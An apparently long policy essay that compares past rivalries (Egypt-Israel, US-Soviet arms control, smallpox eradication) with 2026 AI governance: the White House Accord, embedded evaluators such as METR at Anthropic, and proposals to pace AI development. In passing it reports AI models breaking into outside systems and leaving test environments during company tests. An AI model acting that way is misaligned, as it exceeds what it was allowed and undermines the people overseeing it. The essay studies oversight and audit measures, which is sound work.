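The UN envoy Gunnar Jarring and the American secretary of state William Rogers both tried and failed to mediate a settlement after the 1967 war. After the war of October 1973, Rogers's successor, Henry Kissinger, flew back and forth between the two governments, and in January 1974 they agreed to separate their armies near the Suez Canal. The earlier mediation might have softened up the two sides, but the 1973 war is a simpler explanation, since it had shown them the danger of leaving things as they were.

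The next Israeli withdrawal required American pressure. After talks broke down in March 1975, President Gerald Ford announced a "reassessment" of relations with Israel and held back new arms deals. That September Israel agreed to leave two mountain passes and an oil field in the Sinai. In return, the United States promised Israel more aid and help with oil supplies. It also agreed to send up to 200 American civilians to staff watch stations near the passes. American aircraft photographed the area every seven to ten days, and both Egypt and Israel received the results, so neither had to rely on the other's account of where its troops were.

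Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 without American prompting, partly because he doubted that the large peace conference Washington was planning with the Soviet Union would get anywhere. But direct contact between the leaders didn't produce a treaty, and in September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought Sadat and Begin to Camp David for thirteen days. They got on so badly that Carter's staff mostly dealt with them separately, taking a single American draft back and forth and revising it more than twenty times. One obstacle was that Israel would lose its airfields in the Sinai, so Carter offered American help to build replacements in the Negev desert.

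The treaty of March 1979 came with about $4.8 billion in American aid, mostly loans, with $3 billion for Israel and the rest for Egypt. The guarantee was much vaguer. Carter promised that if either side broke the treaty, the United States would consult both and take whatever other action it thought appropriate. Israel got a firmer promise in a separate memorandum, to which Egypt objected. When the Soviet Union opposed a UN force to monitor the treaty, the United States organised a multinational one outside the UN, which began work in April 1982.

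The guarantee probably did the least to keep the peace, because it committed Washington to very little. The effect of aid is harder to judge because there has been no year without it to compare. The closest test began in October 2013, when the United States suspended part of its military aid to Egypt after the army had overthrown the elected president. The treaty held throughout the suspension, which ended in March 2015, and the Egyptian and Israeli armies continued to cooperate against militants in the Sinai. This weakens the idea that Egypt keeps the treaty only because Washington pays it to, although the United States never cut off aid completely.

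Inspection mattered more, chiefly because it was combined with limits on troops. UN soldiers had been in the Sinai earlier, but they left in May 1967 when Nasser told them to, and war broke out less than three weeks later. Under the 1979 arrangements, neither side can send the observers away by itself. The treaty also bars Egypt from keeping a large force in the eastern Sinai, so an invading Egyptian army would have to cross a long stretch of desert in view of the observers.

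But the settlement itself was probably the most important reason the peace lasted. Egypt got back nearly all the land it had fought for, and Israel no longer faced the largest Arab army. Kissinger also arranged the separation of Israeli and Syrian forces in 1974, and UN observers have watched the line since then. That front stayed mostly quiet for decades, although the two armies fought in Lebanon in 1982. Observers could limit fighting on the front, but Israel kept the Golan Heights, Syria still wanted the land, and the rivalry continued.

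Egypt and Israel probably needed American mediation and money to reach the settlement, or at least to reach it by 1979. They then had their own reasons to keep it, so Beardsley's warning about outside pressure seems not to have applied.

### The White House Accord

The American government has far more power over its own AI companies than it ever had over Egypt or Israel, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. Yet for most of Trump's second term, his administration has tried to reduce AI regulation.

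In January 2025 Trump revoked several of Joe Biden's AI directives, and on July 23 his administration published a plan for American leadership in AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, says the plan called for removing regulations, considering a state's approach to AI when awarding federal funds, and reviewing actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The plan also prioritized testing models and researching how they work, so the administration objected more to rules than to safety research.

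*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the government was meeting the companies to end confusion over how it treats frontier models, but kept its rulebook private. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, quietly encouraged some oversight. Other officials, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, worried that new rules would slow development or reduce competition.

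On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what each company is supposed to set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and that prevent it from breaking into computer systems;
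- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The provision on computer break-ins was clearly a response to tests, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models got into outside systems or otherwise went beyond the test environment.

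The board committee may be the most useful of these measures. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The executives might have dismissed warnings from another internal team too, but a board committee could overrule the executives if its members were independent enough to want to.

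On December 3, officials met the companies and announced the accord's first deadlines. The companies agreed to do three things by December 31, 2026: form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they would put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

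Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on the last day of December and hold its board review a month later, before the auditor had found anything. The dates are still an improvement, because anyone will soon be able to ask whether a company has an auditor.

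### Who enforces it

Nobody has a specific duty to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to the text, though, its measures might eventually become law. Both Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, but Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

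Officials can appeal to legal risk, which gives executives a stronger reason than moral duty to take an auditor's findings seriously. According to Curi, officials believe that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law, which could rival traditional oversight. If a company tells investors that its controls work while its auditor tells the board that they don't, shareholders can sue and regulators can investigate.

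But securities law mainly punishes misleading investors, so a company can comply by disclosing that its product is dangerous. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. An investor who buys shares after reading this would have trouble claiming to have been misled about the risk. Such a disclosure does little to protect people who aren't shareholders, who would bear most of the harm from a serious accident.

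The FTC is another possible enforcer, because it can act against companies that deceive the public by breaking their promises. In 2019, for example, it fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). But a deception case would be difficult, because the accord's promises are loose enough for companies to set themselves standards they are unlikely to break. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

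The auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of this dependence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI auditors have no agreed limit to measure against, which gives them more room to please a client. The accord would be stronger if someone other than the company chose and paid the auditor, though this might be difficult while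 so few people are qualified to do the work.

The accord has another weakness if it is meant to help rivals trust each other. An auditor's findings go to the audited company's own board, whereas in the Sinai both governments received the American photographs. OpenAI would not necessarily learn whether Anthropic had passed or failed an audit, so neither company would have much more reason than before to believe that the other was being careful. Amodei's separate proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a company, would help only if the evaluators could tell others what they found.

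The government has other ways to learn what the companies are doing. The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of new models, and has reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's 120 days run out in February 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi that it might divide AI regulation among several agencies and that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. He also said that everyone in the administration agreed on the need to win. The government would be an awkward guarantor of an agreement to be careful, because it wants the companies to move quickly.

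### What Congress might add

Congress could move the government from hosting meetings to regulating AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals as of early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest rules on release and would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

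Any of these would give the companies some assurance, which the accord lacks, that a competitor can't ignore the rules without consequences. This could help a cautious developer, since it would lose less business by waiting. But the president still opposes federal legislation, and a bill would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take eighteen months to take effect, and Amodei estimates that more dangerous agents could arrive well before then.

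### The United States and China

No government could do the same for the United States and China. Each can veto UN Security Council action against itself. Neither depends on an outside patron for aid or weapons the way Egypt and Israel depended on Washington. A third country could promise to punish whichever side broke an agreement on AI, but neither side would have much reason to believe it.

The United States and China could still use a mediator. In 1971 Pakistan carried messages between Washington and Beijing and helped Kissinger make a secret trip to China. Pakistan could not force either country to do anything, but it was useful because both trusted it to keep a secret. A small country with good relations with both could do the same today.

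Inspection might also be possible. Amodei has proposed several levels of agreement with China, and ABC News reports that he thinks the most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models for such risks before release, possibly through a global standards body. That body could report a failed test but would have no power to stop the release, so the two governments would have to decide how to respond. Each would keep the agreement only as long as it expected to lose more than it gained by breaking it.

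## Concessions, reciprocity and settlement of the disputed issue

Promises are easier to keep when the two sides no longer want the same thing. Neighbouring rivals often want the same land, and Owsiak and Rider (2013) found in *Clearing the Hurdle* that they are more likely to end their rivalry if they settle their borders.

Some of this effect may run the other way, since governments that have already decided to get along will find it easier to agree on a border. The dating of endings also matters, because Bennett's *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* counts a rivalry as over only after a settlement, so anyone using its dates will find that settlements and endings go together.

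A border treaty can also leave the main quarrel unresolved. In 1975 Iran and Iraq agreed to set their border along the deepest channel of the Shatt al-Arab river, and Iran stopped helping Kurdish rebels in Iraq. Five years later Saddam Hussein renounced the agreement and invaded Iran. Iraq had signed it from a position of weakness, and by 1980 Iran's revolution had made Iran look weak. The two governments were also competing for leadership of the Gulf, which the agreement did not settle.

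Leadership is a positional issue, which is harder to settle because rivals cannot divide first place. States have occasionally agreed on rank anyway, but such agreements last only as long as the lower-ranked side accepts its place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. It halted an expensive building race, but many Japanese officers resented the lower figure. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later.

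### Whether first place in AI can be shared

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rivals can often settle a dispute over something indivisible by having the side that gets it compensate the other. AI companies could do this in principle. Suppose the first company to build a vastly more capable system earns 100 and the other earns nothing, and that racing carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Cooperating reduces that chance to 5 percent. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that avoids disaster, it can expect 64 from racing, and the follower can expect 16. Cooperating would give them an expected 95 to share, so both would gain from any deal that gave the leader between 64 and 79.

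The deal fails if the companies disagree about who is ahead. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 48 from racing, and together they will demand 96 when there is only 95 to share. The winner would also have to pay after winning, when it might be too powerful for anyone to force it to.

OpenAI made a more generous offer in its Charter of April 2018. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would give up first place rather than divide it, and the other project would have more time for safety because OpenAI would no longer be competing with it.

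But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor is value-aligned, and companies whose leaders accuse each other of dishonesty are unlikely to agree on that. The Charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements. Amodei now writes that AI is starting to build its own successors across the industry, so Anthropic could argue that the trigger is close, but the two companies are still competing.

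Other proposals would share the profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reach an extraordinary level, such as 1 percent of the world's output. Companies have reason to make the promise early, because it costs little while profits of that size seem remote. But it may be hard to keep in place later. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Sharing profits also would not settle who controls the most powerful system, which matters more than money to people who think the wrong owner would be dangerous.

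If rivals can't settle the main issue, they may still be able to make each other less afraid.

### Osgood's strategy

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out a way to do this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side starts making small concessions without waiting for a negotiation, roughly as follows:

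1. It announces that it is trying to reduce tension, and describes each step before taking it.
2. It takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing.
3. It invites the rival to respond in kind, but lets the rival choose how.
4. It picks steps that the rival can check.
5. It keeps enough strength to defend itself, and retaliates if the rival takes advantage.
6. It takes bigger risks as the rival responds.

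Under simple tit for tat, each side copies the other's last move, so once both are hostile, they stay hostile. Osgood's strategy is meant to end this cycle by having one side announce and make a concession. Without the announcement, the rival could mistake the concession for weakness or a trick.

Psychologists tested these ideas with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. Often the partner was following a researcher's script. Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experiments in 1978 and found broad support for Osgood. People cooperated more with a partner who announced cooperative moves and then made them. But unlimited kindness worked badly, and when Shure, Meeker and Hansford gave players a pacifist partner in 1965, most went on exploiting the partner.

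The players were mostly students, who risked only a few dollars by trusting the wrong partner and faced no hard-liners at home. The experiments make Osgood's psychology more believable, but they can't show that it works on governments.

### Measuring reciprocity between great powers

For that, Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman turned to news reports. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), they used data that scored what the United States, the Soviet Union and China did to one another, from very hostile to very cooperative, and tested how each country's behaviour depended on what the others had just done. Governments mostly carried on as before, but they also tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. A stripped-down version of such a model is

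$$A_t = bA_{t-1} + cB_{t-1}$$

where $A_t$ is how cooperative one state is towards its rival this month and $B_{t-1}$ is how cooperative the rival was last month. The number $b$ measures habit and $c$ measures reciprocity.

Let $b$ be 0.5 and $c$ be 0.3 for both states, and suppose one of them makes a single gesture worth 10 points. A month later, its own cooperation is worth 5 points and its rival's is worth 3. The total falls by a fifth each month, so less than one point is left after a year. If the first state instead makes the same gesture every month, the rival's cooperation climbs towards 19 points. Goldstein and Freeman also thought sustained initiatives were more promising than isolated ones.

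A positive $c$ can appear even when neither side is responding to the other. If the same crisis frightens two governments and one reacts a month sooner, the data will look like an offer and a reply.

### The thaw of 1963

The best-known attempt at something like Osgood's strategy came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained.

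Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow largely stopped jamming the Voice of America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said his country had stopped producing strategic bombers. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for emergencies. By late July they and Britain had negotiated a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, and they signed it on August 5. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, and both countries backed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

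The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy Experiment" in a 1967 article and thought it supported the theory. He also acknowledged that many of the steps required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and the Soviet Union may have been replacing bombers with missiles anyway.

The size of the speech's effect is also uncertain. The missile crisis had scared both leaders. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, whose delegation was in Moscow that July for talks that were failing, so an outside threat could explain his interest in a deal with Washington. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. Kennedy's announcement probably made an agreement easier to reach that summer, but other factors contributed a lot.

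The thaw slowed in the autumn, even before Kennedy's assassination in November. The treaty and the hot line survived, but both countries kept testing underground and building missiles. By Thompson and Dreyer's dates, their rivalry lasted another 26 years.

### What makes a concession convincing

The 1963 steps required little sacrifice, so a hostile government could have taken most of them too. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that to change a suspicious rival's mind, a concession must be a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy side would be willing to take but an untrustworthy one wouldn't.

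Suppose a concession has a chance $p$ of winning the rival's cooperation. That cooperation is worth $V_T$ to a trustworthy side and $V_U$ to an untrustworthy one, and the concession costs them $c_T$ and $c_U$. It separates the two if

$$c_T < pV_T \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_U > pV_U$$

To show that a side can be trusted, a concession has to give up something that mainly an untrustworthy side would want. A large sacrifice isn't enough by itself, because an untrustworthy side may gain more than an honest one from fooling its rival, and would then be willing to give up more.

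Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions are Kydd's main example. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. A government that meant to invade Western Europe would have badly wanted those tanks, while one worried only about defence could do without them. The cuts were therefore much stronger evidence of peaceful intentions than Kennedy's pause in testing had been.

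Osgood recommends first steps small enough to be safe, while Kydd favors concessions large enough to persuade the other side. The two approaches are compatible if the steps keep growing, so what follows an opening offer matters as much as the offer itself.

### September 12, 2026

At 10 a.m. Washington time on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, without halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

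- Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents.
- Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

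Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever anyone else did.

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. In an interview released that day, he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

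Only Altman made a commitment. He called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In his reply, Musk endorsed a large customer of his data centres and made no commitment for his own company.

Altman may have been reacting to the same events as Amodei rather than responding to an offer from him. He said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Days before the essay, OpenAI had published its own call for mandatory national safety requirements (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. It is hard to tell who moved first, as it is when the same crisis frightens two governments.

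Amodei's announcement still follows Osgood's rules fairly closely. He described a series of steps in advance, took the first without conditions, and invited competitors to match it. Evaluators don't slow Anthropic down, so it could keep competing even if nobody followed. The main departure from the rules was that the essay set no date for the evaluators to start.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

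Within a week, on September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

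Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what independent evaluators may see or how they should report it. It will pay Accenture for the evaluation itself, though it said that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, with the largest deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code.

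Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a better test. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information from the reports.

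Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's findings, published on November 5, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's team at Anthropic put in the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the current acceleration.

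METR's staff had already been working at Anthropic for a month when Amodei promised in his September essay to let evaluators in. Part of the concession therefore made public something already under way, which makes it harder to treat the essay as the beginning.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

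Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust, but METR's conclusions still revealed things Anthropic had not made public. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that put the central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

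Companies tie their precautions to thresholds, so it matters whether the figure is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Amodei had conceded the general problem in September, writing of his company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

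### How much the concession costs

The billion dollars is weak evidence by Kydd's standard. It comes to $200 million a year over five years, which a careless company with the same income could pay just as easily. Opening itself to scrutiny is a better signal, because a careless company has more to hide.

Allowing a company to redact makes its decision to admit evaluators a weaker signal that it is careful. Suppose competitors think there is a 50 percent chance that a company is careful, and that every careful company admits evaluators. If only one careless company in five would also admit them, seeing a company do so raises that estimate to 83 percent. If the right to redact makes admission safe enough for four careless companies in five, the estimate rises only to 56 percent.

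Anthropic's concession is meaningful because METR is free to report the redactions and publish unwelcome conclusions. METR had already shown that it would publish such conclusions. In May, before the embedding, METR (2026) wrote of the corresponding section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, which it probably would not have done if it wanted a compliant examiner.

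But accurate information about a rival isn't always reassuring. Someone at OpenAI who read in November that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before would have learned that the competition was speeding up. In the Sinai, each army wanted to see that the other was staying put. Evaluators will calm a race only if they can also report that a company is holding back, and to do that they need the company to make a commitment about speed that they can check.

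Altman's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 looks more expensive than letting evaluators in, because OpenAI forgoes money from public investors. However, a company that doubted it would get a good price would also have reason to wait. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which motive explains the delay, so it is an ambiguous signal even if Altman gave his real reason. The clearest response to Anthropic would be a report from inside OpenAI as uncomfortable as METR's.

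### The critics' reading

On September 12, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, or "an election-season psyop". The midterm elections were less than two months away. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accusing Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

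Later events have weakened the election charge more than the other one. METR was still working in Anthropic's offices in late October and published two days after the vote, when the company had nothing left to gain from the campaign.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) makes the more careful case for capture. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise the plan when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have those supervisors. He expects that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that the arrangement will more closely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.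 He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Anthropic has partly addressed the objection about money. It has proposed requiring large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and creating a system that rates and assigns evaluators so that companies can't choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder. This resembles the approach that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat. Accenture would presumably not qualify, because it is a paid contractor. The objection about authority will remain until a law makes the access permanent.

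The charge that the plan favours the leader is the hardest to dismiss. Karpf considers Anthropic to be winning the race, and a limit on speed tends to keep competitors in the order they held when they signed, as the naval treaty did with Japan. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha defended Amodei against similar suspicions about an earlier essay by saying that he had argued the same way when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That is good evidence that Amodei means it, but a sincere plan can still benefit the person who proposes it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes pacing easier for the leader to accept, but it also means that supporting it reveals little about anyone's motives.

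Some of the resistance comes from distrust of the whole industry. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false. More trustworthy people wouldn't solve this problem. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising because there were scores to examine, but certifying that a model was safe would be much harder.

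### The second essay

Osgood's strategy calls for further steps after the first, and Amodei announced some in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, it can withdraw those steps, just as earlier in the year it loosened its promise to pause development.

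The essay also explains how Amodei expects competitors to respond even if they don't trust him. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It could well spread practices that recruits can see and like, such as outside evaluators. It is less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that falls behind becomes less attractive to researchers.

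China's developers are largely outside this labour market, and Berkowitz found no comparable change of attitude among them. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Osgood similarly warned against conceding so much that a rival could exploit it. But to stay within that limit, American companies would need to know how large their lead was, and if they overestimated it, they could lose it without noticing. A Chinese developer also has little reason to treat a slowdown as a concession if the Americans plan to stay ahead throughout.

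## Cooperating on a shared danger while the rivalry continues

Osgood wanted concessions to make rivals less hostile. Some rivals have worked together against a particular danger without becoming less hostile. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox, and they limited some of their nuclear weapons while continuing to build others.

Such cases prove that rivals can cooperate this way, but not that they often do, because failures attract less attention. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, the Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed. The more useful questions are what the rivals shared, how one could have caught the other cheating, and whether AI developers could do the same.

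### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the WHO's programme from 1966, and the American company Wyeth let the WHO use a new two-pronged needle without paying royalties. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

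A government could cheat by hiding a smallpox outbreak, as Iran's did in the early 1970s. But smallpox spreads and causes an obvious rash, and it soon turned up in Iraq and Syria. The WHO also paid rewards for reports of cases, and it certified a country as free of the disease only after two years of searching had found none.

The Soviet Union did cheat, but outside the smallpox eradication programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said that the military had stockpiled tons of smallpox virus as a weapon. In 1971 an outbreak in the Kazakh port of Aralsk, probably the result of a weapons test, killed three people, and Moscow did not tell the WHO. Eradication succeeded anyway, because vaccinating a village protected it whatever the Soviet military was doing. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, by contrast,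 had no inspections and depended on Moscow's honesty. The secret weapons programme grew after Moscow signed it.

Cooperating against smallpox was easier than cooperating on AI safety, mainly because smallpox was not a commercial product. The vaccine also gave recipient countries no military advantage, whereas a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it a better product.

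### Arms control

Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in that each side wanted the dangerous thing for itself. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences. They counted launchers rather than missiles largely because satellites could see the launchers. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

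This arrangement exposed at least one large violation. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and didn't admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. But the limit on launchers didn't stop the arms race, because both sides put more warheads on each missile. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could similarly push developers to find more efficient ways of training them.

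Some limits were hard to check even when both sides were honest. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but seismologists far away could estimate the size of an explosion only to within about a factor of two. A country that tested at exactly the limit would have seemed to break it about half the time. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The treaty came into force two years later.

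AI has the same measurement problem. METR estimated that Anthropic's acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the estimate couldn't have shown whether the company was respecting a limit of 2 times.

The two governments also learned to inspect without seeing everything. After they agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked what came out of the gates, but they could not roam the factories to study how the other side built its missiles.

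Trained AI models are harder to count than missiles, which are large and have to be built in a factory, because a model is a file that an engineer can copy. A better training method may also leave no trace that an outsider could see. A rival could count large data centres, which are visible from space and use a great deal of electricity, but a satellite can't show what the chips inside are computing.

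### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Electricity companies are a better comparison for AI companies than governments are. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but corrected it in time. Nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

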